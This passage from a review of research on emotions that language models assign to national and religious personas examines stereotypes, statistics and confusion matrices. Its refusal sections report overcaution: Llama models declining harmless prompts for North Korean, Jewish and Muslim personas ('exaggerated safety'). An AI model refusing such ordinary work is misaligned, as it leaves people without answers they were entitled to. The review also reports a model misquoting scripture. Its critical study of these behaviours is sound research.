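| India | 57 | 7 (12%) |
| United States | 80 | 0 |

The American topics concern situations, such as being singled out in public (12 explanations), losing someone close (11) or having an argument (9). The two largest Chinese topics both have "Chinese" and "culture" among their key words. The models thus seem to have treated Americans as having no particular culture and explained their feelings by the event alone, while attributing a Chinese person's feelings to being Chinese. India is a partial exception, which suggests that the difference is not simply between Western and non-Western countries.

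The counts give less support to the more specific claims about family dishonour and individual rights. Harmony is a key word in a Chinese topic with 27 explanations, but the topic about dishonour has only five. Six more Chinese explanations belong to a topic about lying, family, shame and reputation, which also appears for Malawi (7), Russia (5) and Cuba (5). The United States has seven explanations in a topic whose key words include lying, shame and parents, but neither freedom nor rights is among its key words. These numbers are only a rough guide because explanations from different countries share topics. For instance, "Somali" is a key word in one of China's topics.

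The models sometimes switched languages to suit the persona. Four of the ten Cuban topics, with 68 explanations between them, include the Spanish word *tristeza* (sadness). If the models also did this in the main experiment, a count of English words would have missed some of the sadness they attributed to Spanish-speaking countries.

The explanations may not reveal why a model chose an emotion. In the published examples, the model names the emotion first and gives the reason second. Once it has written "shame" for a Chinese person, it only has to produce a plausible reason for shame, and it could cite Confucian values whether or not they influenced the choice.

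### Refusals

Llama refused to answer 5.98 per cent of the prompts for Asia-Pacific personas, compared with 3.34 to 3.82 per cent for those from the other four regions. Out of about 2.5 million prompts each, Mistral refused 246, Gemma seven and GPT-4o-mini none.

Four countries account for the high Asia-Pacific figure. Llama refused 27.1 per cent of the prompts for North Korea, 14.8 per cent for Saudi Arabia, and about 9.4 per cent each for Iraq and Afghanistan. Without them, the region's rate falls to 3.9 per cent, almost the same as in Eastern and Western Europe. War or authoritarian government might explain the refusals for these countries, and for Ukraine, Somalia and Russia, which had rates of around 6 per cent. But Switzerland and Germany were also among the ten countries with the most refusals, at just over 5 per cent.

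For North Korea, Llama refused to answer even about harmless events, such as a father coming home after a long illness. Kamruzzaman and colleagues suspect that safety training had made the model too cautious about certain nationalities. Their method detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "don't", so it may also have counted answers like "Anger, because friends don't lie" as refusals.

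*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested refusals in 16 models with 15 personas that varied by gender, race, religion or disability. Llama3.2-3B refused nothing when judging a text's logic or politeness, and only 0.1 per cent of prompts about offensiveness. Gemma2-9B refused 13.2 per cent of the offensiveness prompts, although in the emotion experiment it had answered nearly everything and Llama3.2-3B had been the more cautious of the two. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that the choice of model and task mattered more than the persona, and concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas on refusals. But their personas did not include nationalities, so the North Korean result may still be a real effect of the country.

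Refusals also affect the emotion counts. Llama answered fewer than three quarters of the prompts for North Korea, and the missing answers are not random. In the countries with the most refusals, the models tended to decline prompts about events involving family and friends, which often lead to shame, guilt and anger.

### What the significance tests can show

Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared the regions with chi-squared tests, which check whether two groups' counts differ by more than chance would normally produce. They ran 400 tests, comparing every pair of regions on each model's ten most frequent emotions, and 380 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results, so the models' answers almost certainly vary by region.

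A single persona instruction produces up to 168,630 answers per region, so even a tiny difference between regions can be statistically significant. If 5 per cent of the answers in one region were shame, 5.15 per cent in another would be significantly different, though nobody would notice that gap while using a chatbot. The paper reports no effect sizes, such as differences in percentage points, which would distinguish this gap from one of 5 per cent against 15.

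With so much data, the few non-significant differences mean that two regions had almost identical results. Gemma associated shame with African personas about as much as with Asia-Pacific ones (the difference was not significant, p = 0.18). The explanations for Malawi fit this result, since their largest topic combines shame with community, respect and elders. "Asian shame" is therefore a misleading name for the pattern, at least for Gemma. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini attributed sadness to African personas about as often as to Asia-Pacific ones (p = 0.20), although the paper presents sadness as typical of Asia-Pacific personas.

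The tests also treat every answer as separate evidence about a region, even though each region contains only 22 countries. One or two unusual countries can shift a region's total, as North Korea did with the refusals. A better test would calculate one figure for each country and check whether one region's 22 figures tend to be higher than another's.

The table of gender results gives a chi-squared value of 0.376 for the difference in anger between African men and women, with a p-value below 0.001. In a test of this kind, a p-value that low requires a chi-squared value of about 10.8. Several other rows have the same mismatch, so either the test values or the p-values are wrong, and the table can't be used to judge whether the gender differences are significant.

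### What the regions combine

The UN's regional groups were a convenient way to organize 110 countries, but they are not cultural units. According to the United Nations' *Groups of Member States*, they formed to distribute seats on UN bodies fairly and formally exist for "electoral and ceremonial purposes". Kamruzzaman and colleagues cite *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs* (2025) as a precedent. That paper examined how models playing different nationalities judge other nations, a subject that political groupings arguably suit better than they suit emotions.

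The problem is most serious for Asia-Pacific. The 22 Asia-Pacific countries in the study's sample include China, Japan, Mongolia and the two Koreas, but also India, Thailand, Cyprus, Tuvalu and about ten Muslim-majority countries, among them Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Afghanistan, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The group also includes Türkiye, although the UN counts it as Western in elections.

A high regional figure for shame could therefore come from what the models associate with Confucianism, with Islam, or with both. It could arise even if the models attributed no more shame to East Asian personas than to Western ones. Only separate averages for East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East could support the East Asian explanation that the paper's Chinese examples suggest. Even these averages would not fully separate nationality from religion, since a model told to play a Saudi will probably assume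 that the person is Muslim.

### Missing comparisons

The experiment has no condition without a persona, so it can't show whether an Asian nationality raises the amount of shame above the model's usual level or a Western nationality lowers it. Free answers also have no direct human counterpart in ISEAR. Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared the models with the original respondents only in their forced-choice experiments, where the models matched the respondents well on joy and sadness but much less well on shame and anger.

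Adding irrelevant details to the prompts would also give a baseline for judging the size of the regional patterns in the emotion experiment. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) tested such details with GPT-4o and Claude on rating tasks. Some changed the ratings more than demographic details did, though demographic details had more systematic effects. The regional patterns in the emotion experiment also look systematic, so they are probably not just a reaction to extra words.

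The three persona instructions test only a narrow range of wordings, because all of them directly tell the model to be a person from the named country. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identified nine common types of persona prompt, including interviews and prompts that suggest an identity through a name. Averaging over three similar instructions does not show whether the regional patterns would hold with the other types.

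*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) used a design that would address several of these problems, although it studied ratings of texts rather than emotions. It compared 23 models with and without a demographic profile, repeated the test with an interview-style prompt, and scored the results against ratings from people in those groups. It also recorded the probability each model gave every possible answer, instead of a single reply. For the quarrel over the new house, this method could show whether the probability of shame rose from 5 to 90 per cent when the persona became Chinese, or only from 45 to 55.

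## Free-answer experiments with religious personas

Experiments with national personas can't fully separate religion from nationality. *Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by naming a religion and no country. The seven models tested, from 2023 and 2024, attributed different emotions to different believers. Several attributed a lot of guilt to Catholics, but nearly as much to Protestants and Jews. The group with the most shame varied from model to model.

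### How the experiment worked

The 19 personas were one non-religious persona and Buddhists, Hindus, Jews, Muslims, Catholics and Protestants, each at three levels of observance. For example, a cultural Catholic identifies with the Catholic heritage without practising, a practising Catholic regularly observes the traditions, and a devout Catholic is firmly committed to the faith.

Five of the models came from Meta: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. The others were Mistral-7B and GPT-4o, a larger model than the GPT-4o-mini that Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested. Each model responded to 7,586 ISEAR events under each of the three usual persona instructions, for a total of 22,758 prompts per persona and model, and about three million overall.

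The models often replied with a sentence instead of one word. The researchers searched these replies for phrases such as "I would feel a deep sense of" and took the emotion that followed. This let them keep many answers that Kamruzzaman and colleagues would have thrown away. The paper's appendix lists how often each model used its 25 most frequent labels for each religious persona. Dividing a count by 22,758 gives the label's share of the prompts.

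These counts combine the answers to all three instructions, so a label's 20 per cent share might come mostly from one wording. The appendix also leaves out the non-religious persona, which appears only in charts, so the counts allow comparisons between religions but not with no religion. ISEAR recorded each respondent's religion, but the study did not compare the answers models gave as Catholics or Hindus with those of ISEAR's Catholic and Hindu respondents.

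### Guilt in GPT-4o's answers

GPT-4o answered guilt 4,457 times for cultural Catholics (19.6 per cent of the prompts), 2,030 times for cultural Hindus (8.9 per cent) and 511 times for cultural Buddhists (2.2 per cent). These differences are larger than the paper's text suggests. According to the text, GPT-4o showed only small differences between religions, except for Buddhists.

| Share of GPT-4o's prompts answered with guilt | Cultural | Practising | Devout |
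|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| Protestant | 17% | 13% | 15% |
| Jewish | 16% | 12% | 12% |
| Muslim | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Hindu | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Buddhist | 2% | 1% | 1% |

About 14 per cent of ISEAR events come from students who were asked for an event that caused guilt. This is only a rough baseline for free answers, since the models had many more words to choose from than the students did. But it suggests that GPT-4o did not attribute guilt to Catholic personas unusually often. The rate was very close to 14 per cent for practising and devout Catholics, and somewhat higher for cultural Catholics. Buddhist personas were much further from 14 per cent, because GPT-4o almost never gave them guilt.

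The results also show little that is specific to Catholics. The figure is less than three percentage points higher for cultural Catholics than for cultural Protestants, and it is slightly higher for devout Protestants than for devout Catholics.

Counting only "guilt" makes Catholics and Buddhists look more different than they were in the models' answers. GPT-4o often answered "regret" for Buddhists, but seldom for Catholics. For practising believers, the answer was "guilt" on 15 per cent of the Catholic prompts and 1 per cent of the Buddhist ones. Adding "remorse" and "regret" brings the totals to about 20 and 13 per cent, which halves the gap. The words are not interchangeable, however, since people can regret missing a train without having done anything wrong.

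### Why guilt falls with observance

GPT-4o attributed guilt to devout believers less often than to cultural ones in all six groups. For Catholics, the count fell from 4,457 to 3,294. Mistral and all three Llama 2 models also attributed guilt less often to devout Catholics. Llama2-13b, for example, did so in 6 per cent of the prompts for devout Catholics, compared with 15 per cent for cultural ones.

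The pattern fits better with how English speakers talk about Catholic guilt than with Catholic teaching about sin and confession. The devout take that teaching most seriously, so one would expect models working from it to attribute more guilt to devout Catholics than to non-practising ones. English speakers often use the phrase "Catholic guilt" for people who grew up in the Church and no longer practise, and the novels, memoirs and jokes in a model's training data would mostly use it in that sense. The models might also have inferred that someone who calls themselves Catholic but skips Mass has something to feel guilty about.

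Neither explanation accounts for the other religions. Hindu guilt is not a common stereotype, yet GPT-4o also attributed guilt to cultural Hindus more often than to devout ones. A more general explanation is that the word "devout" prompted a more religious vocabulary, which left less room for everyday words such as "guilt". GPT-4o attributed sorrow to cultural Catholics 2 per cent of the time and to devout Catholics 8 per cent of the time, and it attributed gratitude to devout Muslims several times as often as to cultural Muslims.

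The remorse answers support this explanation. GPT-4o almost never answered remorse for cultural Catholics, but did for about 4 per cent of the prompts about devout ones. The combined share of guilt and remorse is only one or two percentage points lower for devout Catholics than for cultural ones. For Hindus, it rises from 11 per cent for cultural personas to 13 per cent for devout ones. So GPT-4o seems to have attributed about as much guilty feeling to devout Catholics as to cultural ones, but used a more penitent word for some of it. This is closer to Vaisey and Smith's finding that devout Catholic teenagers in America did not report more guilt than lax ones.

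The larger Llama 2 models partly replaced guilt with shame for some devout personas. Llama2-70b answered guilt for 25 per cent of the prompts for cultural Jews and shame for 6 per cent. For devout Jews, it answered guilt for 12 per cent and shame for 18 per cent. Llama2-13b shifted similarly for Catholics, although shame rose less than guilt fell. A psychologist might conclude that these models portray lapsed believers as condemning what they did and devout ones as condemning themselves. GPT-4o did not show this shift, since it hardly used the word "shame" for anyone.

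### Guilt and shame across the models

Whether the answers reproduced the popular stereotypes of Catholic and Jewish guilt depended heavily on the model.

| Share of prompts for cultural believers | Guilt, Catholics | Guilt, Protestants | Guilt, Jews | Shame, Catholics | Shame, Jews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 7% | 20% | 1% | 12% | 39% |
| Llama2-13b | 15% | 15% | 15% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama2-70b | 26% | 23% | 25% | 19% | 6% |
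| Mistral-7B | 1% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 17% | 16% | 1% | under 1% |

Llama2-7b attributed shame to cultural Jews in 39 per cent of cases, more than three times its figure for cultural Catholics. The two larger Llama 2 models attributed shame more often to cultural Catholics. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues describe a marked distortion towards shame for Jews in the Llama 2 family, but their charts pool the three sizes, and about four fifths of the shame answers for cultural Jews came from Llama2-7b. A study that tested only Llama2-70b would have reported a stereotype of Jewish guilt instead.

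A finding about Christians has the same problem. The paper reports high rates of sorrow for Catholics and suggests that they may reflect the Catholic emphasis on confession and the suffering of Christ, in contrast to the Protestant doctrine that faith alone absolves a person of sin. For cultural believers, the contrast comes from Llama2-7b, which answered sorrow for 32 per cent of the Catholic prompts and 10 per cent of the Protestant ones. In Llama2-13b and Llama2-70b, sorrow makes up about 1 per cent of the answers for cultural Catholics. If Llama2-7b had learned that Protestants rely on faith to absolve them of sin, it is also odd that it answered guilt nearly three times as often for cultural Protestants as for cultural Catholics.

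Mistral rarely used the words "guilt" and "shame". Its typical answer for Catholics was regret (about 23 per cent for practising Catholics), and it attributed guilt slightly more often to cultural Jews and Hindus than to Christians. Counting only "guilt" and "shame" would therefore understate how much self-blame Mistral attributes to these groups.

The models differ so much that it is hard to trace their answers to something as stable as a religion's teaching. The large text collections used to train them must overlap a good deal, but developers then train chat models further on selected examples and ratings, and this can easily change which of several similar words a model is most likely to produce. The researchers' temperature setting of zero magnifies any such change, because a slightly higher probability for "shame" than for "guilt" can turn into thousands of answers of "shame".

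### One emotion for Buddhists

The most consistent finding was that every model tended to answer "compassion" for Buddhists. Mistral did so for 65 per cent of the prompts about cultural Buddhists and 69 per cent of those about devout ones. GPT-4o did so for 33 and 50 per cent, compared with only about 2 per cent for cultural Catholics.

Compassion is a central Buddhist virtue, so the association is not arbitrary, but Mistral's answers depended little on the event. Only about one in seven ISEAR events came from a student who had been asked for a joyful one. Even if Mistral answered compassion for all of those, it must also have given that answer for events that had made somebody angry, afraid, disgusted, sad, ashamed or guilty, and these make up at least half of all the events. A model that gives one answer to most of the negative events is describing an ideal Buddhist more than a person reacting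 to an event.

Llama2-70b is a partial exception. It attributed shame to cultural Buddhists about twice as often as compassion (21 against 11 per cent), and attributed the two equally often to devout Buddhists (22 per cent each). The paper does not discuss this result, which matches no common Western belief about Buddhists.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the models represented the major religions of the United States and Europe with more nuance and stereotyped Hinduism and Buddhism more strongly. The evidence is good for Buddhism, but for Hinduism it depends on the model. GPT-4o's most frequent answer for devout Hindus was gratitude, at 10 per cent, whereas guilt made up 14 per cent of its answers for devout Catholics. By that measure, its answers were slightly more varied for Hindus than for Catholics. The strongest evidence that Hindus were stereotyped comes from the Llama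 models, which often answered in Sanskrit.

### Religious words used as emotions

The Llama models often replaced English emotion words with terms from a religion's own vocabulary. Llama2-7b answered *ahimsa*, the principle of non-violence, or *dharma*, roughly the duties of a good life, to about 65 per cent of the prompts for devout Hindus. Neither is an emotion, so the model had in effect answered a question about Hindu ethics rather than one about emotion.

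The typical answer for Hindus changed from non-violence in the older model to anger in Llama 3. Llama3-8b answered *krodha*, a Sanskrit word for anger or wrath, 6,556 times for cultural Hindus, or 29 per cent of the prompts. Hindu tradition regards *krodha* as something to overcome.

Llama3-8b's most common answer for Jews was *kvetch*, a Yiddish word for complaining, especially about trifles. It made up 27 per cent of the answers for cultural Jews. The word reflects a comic stereotype more than a religious one, and Yiddish was never the language of all Jews. For Muslims, the model often answered *khushu*, a state of humility before God, or *khawf*, a fear of God that includes awe.

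Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues report that such words became more frequent with observance in every religion, and take this as a sign that the predictions are closely tied to religion. That is true of *khushu*, which rose from 14 per cent for cultural Muslims to 21 per cent for devout ones. But *kvetch* fell from 27 per cent for cultural Jews to 17 per cent for devout ones. The Yiddish word followed the same pattern as guilt in GPT-4o's answers, which makes sense if the model learned it from popular culture and not from anything to do with worship.

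Counting only English emotion words misses some ordinary emotions for which the models used borrowed words. Llama3-8b answered "fear" for only 2 per cent of the prompts for practising Muslims, compared with 8 per cent for practising Catholics, but it also answered *khawf* for nearly 10 per cent of the Muslim prompts. For the events where it answered *khawf*, its answers for the non-religious persona were mostly fear and anxiety. Counting *khawf* as fear would make the Muslim personas appear more fearful than the Catholic ones, rather than less. A search for "shame" would also miss *lajja*, which Llama3-70b sometimes answered for Hindus and which Menon and Shweder's participants in Orissa used for something close to shame.

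*Khushu* is harder to translate back because, for the same events, the model's answers for the non-religious persona varied and included frustration and sadness. The model had apparently replaced several different reactions with one pious attitude.

The model sometimes gave the wrong meaning for a word it had used as an answer. For the event "When some friends betrayed my friendship", Llama3-8b with a practising Jewish persona answered *kavod*, Hebrew for honour or respect, but explained it as shame, embarrassment and humiliation. With a devout Jewish persona, it answered *kavanah*, which means intention or concentration in prayer, but explained it as sorrow and disappointment.

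The mistake about *kavod* also affects the counts. Llama3-8b answered *kavod* 2,417 times for devout Jews and "shame" 1,447 times. Shame accounts for 6 per cent of the prompts if every *kavod* is counted as honour, and 17 per cent if every *kavod* is counted as shame. A single explanation can't show which meaning was more common, and the model was not asked to explain its answers in the main experiment.

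The model's quotations from scripture were also unreliable. For the devout Jew, it quoted Proverbs 27:10 as "A friend is a shelter from the storm", which is not what that verse says. For the devout Muslim, it cited Quran 49:11 as a warning about the laughter of polytheists, but the verse tells believers not to ridicule one another. A reader who does not know the texts could easily believe that the answers rest on religious learning.

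### Refusals by religion

Some models refused to play certain religious personas. Refusal rates differed by far the most in Llama2-13b, which refused 55.6 per cent of prompts for Jewish personas, 31.8 per cent for Muslims, 8.5 per cent for Protestants, 7.8 per cent for Hindus and 6.2 per cent for Catholics. It refused very few for Buddhists and almost none for the non-religious persona. Llama3-8b refused 7.7 per cent of prompts for Jewish personas and 7.4 per cent for Muslim ones. Llama2-70b, Llama3-70b and Mistral seldom refused, and GPT-4o never did.

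Researchers call this exaggerated safety, meaning that a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suspect that it happened because so much writing about Jews and Muslims concerns antisemitism, Islamophobia and conflict. Llama 2 was also unusually quick to refuse in general. In *My Answer is C* (2024), Llama2-7b refused up to 51.4 per cent of the questions from an opinion survey, and every question about moral scenarios in a standard multiple-choice test. This general caution explains why Llama 2 refused so much, but not why it refused to answer as a Jewish persona so much more often than as a Buddhist one for the same events.

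Refusals lower the count of every emotion for the groups they affect. Llama2-13b answered "shame" to 2.7 per cent of the prompts for cultural Jews and 7.2 per cent for cultural Catholics. If the refusal rates apply to these two personas and a refused prompt never yielded an emotion, shame makes up about 6 per cent of the remaining Jewish answers and nearly 8 per cent of the Catholic ones, which removes most of the difference. The corrected figures also assume that the model refused all kinds of events equally often, which is doubtful.

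The correction may also be too large, because the published numbers are inconsistent. If Llama2-13b refused 55.6 per cent of the Jewish prompts, it could have named emotions for at most 44.4 per cent. Yet in the appendix, its 25 most frequent labels alone cover about two thirds of those prompts. Most likely, the researchers counted some replies twice. They identified refusals by their first words, such as "I apologize" or "I cannot", and found emotions by searching for other phrases, so a reply that opened with an apology and then named an emotion would have counted as both. If so, Llama2-13b hedged in 55.6 per cent of its replies about Jewish personas but refused outright in a smaller share.

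A later study suggests that such refusals had not disappeared from the Llama family by mid-2024. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer a questionnaire about abortion stigma as 627 personas. Llama-3.1-8B refused at least one of three attempts for 42.6 per cent of the very religious personas, 7.8 per cent of the somewhat religious and 24.0 per cent of those who were not religious. No other model in the study refused at all. Religion may not be the cause, because the personas also differed in age, race and education, and the model refused for 60 per cent of the youngest personas. Abortion is also a far more sensitive subject than most ISEAR events.

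### Tests on newer models

No published study seems to have repeated this experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest successor is *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025), which used Llama 3.1 405B, released by Meta in July 2024. Its prompts describe a scenario and continue with a phrase such as "As a Muslim, I think", after which the model names the emotion involved. The religious personas were Muslim, Christian, Buddhist and Hindu. This tests how a believer would recognize an emotion in a sentence, not what the believer would feel. The study also can't address Catholic or Jewish guilt, because it has no Jewish persona and does not separate Catholics from Protestants.

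*When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a study of financial advice, calls the literature on religious bias "scant and still emerging." It cites *Divine LLaMAs* for the claim that models link religious groups to emotional traits.

The studies that do cover current models address different questions. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) asked commercial models about converting from one religion to another and about the reverse. The models were consistently more positive about some conversions than about the same conversions in the opposite direction. The paper does not call this bias, because religions differ in how open they are to newcomers and what they demand of them. The result makes it unlikely that newer models treat all religions alike, but it doesn't show whether they still attribute more guilt to Catholics than to Buddhists.

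*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) examined how often models mention religion when answering everyday ethical questions. It used 150 questions and gave full credit for any reference to a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. The models tested in May 2026 included GPT 5.5 and Claude 4.7, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026). The paper concludes that current models miss important occasions to draw on religious ideas that many people use. Llama3-8b had the opposite fault when it played a believer, bringing scripture into a quarrel between friends. The two findings are compatible because the 2026 questions did not assign the model a religion. A current model might leave religion out when it has no information about the user and still overuse it when a prompt names a faith.

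## Forced-choice experiments and their confusion matrices

When a model has to pick one of the seven ISEAR emotions, researchers can count how often it mistakes each emotion for another. Models from 2024 often answered sadness for events that people had reported as shame, anger or disgust. They also confused shame with guilt, with some models tending to answer shame and others guilt. Two studies looked for an effect of nationality on these mistakes, but neither published the figures that would show it clearly.

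### How to read a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix has one row for each reported emotion and one column for each label the model gave. In this invented example, a model labels 300 events. People reported 100 of them as sadness, 100 as shame and 100 as guilt.

| Reported emotion | Model answers sadness | Model answers shame | Model answers guilt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 90 | 4 | 6 | 100 |
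| Shame | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| Guilt | 20 | 10 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 140 | 64 | 96 | 300 |

The 210 correct answers lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which gives the model an accuracy of 70 per cent. The other cells show which emotions it confused. For instance, it answered sadness for 30 of the shame events, but shame for only four of the sadness events.

Recall is the share of an emotion's events that the model labels correctly. For sadness it is 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of a label's uses that are correct. For sadness it is 90 out of 140, or 64 per cent. High recall with low precision usually means that the model uses a label too often.

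The prediction ratio measures this directly. It is the number of times the model used a label, divided by the number of events that people reported under that emotion. It equals recall divided by precision, because the number of correct answers cancels out:

recall ÷ precision = (correct ÷ reported) ÷ (correct ÷ used) = used ÷ reported

For sadness the ratio is 140 ÷ 100, or 1.4, so the model used the label 40 per cent too often. The ratio is 0.64 for shame and 0.96 for guilt. The formula is useful because many papers publish recall and precision but not the counts in the matrix.

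A ratio near 1 doesn't mean the model applied the label correctly. In the example, the model missed 30 of the 100 guilt events but wrongly chose "guilt" 26 times, so it used the label 96 times.

In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used confusion matrices to test whether gender stereotypes affected the answers of Llama2-13b, a model from July 2023. When the model played a man, it often chose anger for events that people had reported under other emotions. When it played a woman, it often chose sadness for such events. The paper's recall and precision figures imply that the model predicted anger 1.8 times as often as people reported it when playing a man, and 0.6 times as often when playing a woman. For sadness, the ratios were 1.0 for men and 2.1 for women. The researchers concluded that the model was following stereotypes rather than the reported emotions.

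### Too much sadness

Turdubaeva and Lee applied the method to nationality. They drew 50 events for each of the seven emotions from each of 15 countries, or 5,250 events in all. They left out Norway because it had too few events. Six models then answered every event as a person from each of the 15 countries, giving 472,500 answers. The models, all 2024 versions, were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and two small ones with about 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

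The paper gives recall and precision for each model and emotion, averaged over all personas. Dividing recall by precision produces these prediction ratios.

| Model | Sadness | Shame | Guilt | Anger | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
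| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Four of the six models chose sadness at least one and a half times as often as people had reported it. Mistral chose it for more than a third of the events, although only one in seven came from a student who had been asked about sadness. According to Turdubaeva and Lee, the extra sadness answers were mainly for events that people had reported as anger, disgust or shame. They call this a collapse because the errors mostly went in one direction, from other emotions to sadness.

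Sadness may be the safest guess for an unpleasant event, because nearly all such events involve some loss or disappointment, while anger, shame and guilt also depend on who was to blame. A short description like "Being insulted in front of my parents" doesn't make fully clear who was to blame. But the descriptions alone don't make a model choose sadness too often, since Gemini and Claude were given the same ones and chose it about as often as people had reported it.

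All six models used disgust too rarely, but they were right at least 84 per cent of the time when they did, so they seem to have used it only in clear cases. Turdubaeva and Lee suggest that the models missed moral disgust, which people often describe in similar language to anger. They call disgust the hardest emotion overall, but their table doesn't support this for most of the models. GPT-4o, for example, did worse on anger and shame.

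### Shame or guilt

Every model often confused shame with guilt. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Mistral chose guilt somewhat too often and shame too rarely, and Claude did the reverse. Given the same events and personas, Claude answered "shame" more than twice as often as GPT-4o. A study that tested only one of these two models might therefore wrongly conclude that language models in general over- or underuse shame.

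The four larger models used either shame or guilt about as often as people had reported either emotion, with ratios for the combined counts between 0.94 and 1.11. They differed mainly in how they divided events between the two words. The two small models used the two words about a quarter less often than people had reported the emotions.

The events Claude wrongly labeled as shame can't all have been guilt events. For every 100 shame events, it used the shame label about 161 times, and 82 of those uses were wrong. It missed only 53 of every 100 guilt events, so even if it labeled all 53 as shame, about 29 of the wrong labels must have come from other emotions.

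Turdubaeva and Lee connect the confusion to the familiar contrast between collectivist shame and individualist guilt. That contrast might explain a difference between personas or countries, but the confusion appeared with every persona. A simpler explanation is that shame and guilt are hard to tell apart from one sentence, and some of the ISEAR students also had trouble distinguishing them.

### The writer's country matters more than the persona's

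Every persona answered every event, so the experiment can separate the effect of the origin country from the effect of the persona country. The table gives the lowest and highest average accuracy when the answers are grouped by origin country and when they are grouped by persona country.

| Model | Lowest and highest by origin country | Lowest and highest by persona country |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.75 |
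| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.63 to 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 to 0.78 | 0.69 to 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.46 to 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.64 |

For GPT-4o, the country of the person who wrote the event made a difference of up to 18 percentage points, while the country in the prompt made a difference of three. The other models showed the same contrast. Each origin country has 350 events, so sampling error could shift its average by about five points. That is far too little to explain the gap between the easiest and hardest countries, but it could easily change the order of those in the middle.

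Chinese events were the hardest for all six models, but difficulty did not simply follow a divide between Western and non-Western countries. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on events from Malawi, 0.79 on those from Honduras and 0.78 on those from India, but only 0.73 on American events and 0.69 on Swedish ones. Turdubaeva and Lee name Zambia alongside China as a difficult country, yet GPT-4o scored the same on Zambian events as on Swedish ones.

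Several things could make the Chinese events hard to classify. Some descriptions are short and awkward in translation, such as "Not being able to do well to be chosen for the English lecture". Others depend on a national point of view, and some of the reported emotions may be mistaken.

With GPT-4o, the Chinese persona scored 0.67 on Chinese events, compared with an average of 0.62 over all personas. It also scored slightly above average with Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. With Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model, it had the lowest score of all 15 personas on these events.

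In general, matching the persona to the writer's country barely improved accuracy. GPT-4o averaged 74.1 per cent over the 15 matching pairs and 73.9 per cent over all pairs. Turdubaeva and Lee cite Austria and Malawi as further cases in which matching helped GPT-4o, but several other personas did as well as the Austrian one on Austrian events, and the Indian persona did better than the Malawian one on Malawian events. Telling DeepSeek where an event came from also made little difference.

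The scoring is also a problem when the persona doesn't match the person who reported the emotion. For example, the researchers ask what an American would feel but mark the answer against what a Chinese student felt. One Chinese student reported disgust at seeing girls "dressed up like Americans". GPT-4o answered joy for the American persona, which counts as an error, although an American might well be pleased. If models expressed large and accurate cultural differences, this method would count many of them as mistakes. This probably didn't happen often, because accuracy varied so little between personas.

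### What accuracy can hide

Accuracy depends only on the diagonal of the confusion matrix, so a nationality persona can change many of the labels without changing the number of correct answers. These results therefore don't show that nationality personas have little effect.

Suppose a new persona makes the model in the invented example answer "shame" more often. It changes its answer from "guilt" to "shame" for ten shame events, which corrects ten errors, and for ten guilt events, which adds ten errors. Accuracy stays at 70 per cent, but the number of "shame" answers rises from 64 to 84.

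In the gender experiment, Llama2-13b's average recall across emotions was about 70 per cent with male personas and 65 per cent with female ones. This average is nearly the same as accuracy because ISEAR has almost equal numbers of events for each emotion. The model used anger three times as often for men as for women, but the five-point difference in accuracy does not reveal this.

Turdubaeva and Lee list GPT-4o's answers under five personas for 11 Chinese events, which it mostly got wrong. Its answers as the American, Australian, Bulgarian and Dutch personas each matched the reported emotion twice, but it answered shame four times as the Bulgarian and once as each of the other three.

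| Chinese student's event | Reported emotion | American persona | Bulgarian persona | Indian persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing an exam through laziness | shame | guilt | shame | guilt |
| Being sexually assaulted on a bus while people laughed | anger | fear | sadness | shame |
| Being insulted in front of one's parents | anger | sadness | shame | shame |
| Not doing well enough to be chosen for the English lecture | sadness | sadness | shame | shame |
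| Saying something in public that one should not have said | guilt | shame | shame | shame |

All five personas gave a wrong answer in the assault example, and each error lowers accuracy by the same amount. But the difference between the wrong answers matters a great deal here, because fear is a natural reaction to an attack, while shame suggests that the victim has been disgraced.

The researchers picked these 11 events to illustrate errors, so the events can't be used to estimate how often such shifts occur. They also don't fit a simple contrast between East and West, since the Bulgarian persona received as much shame as the Indian one. The list omits the Chinese persona's answers.

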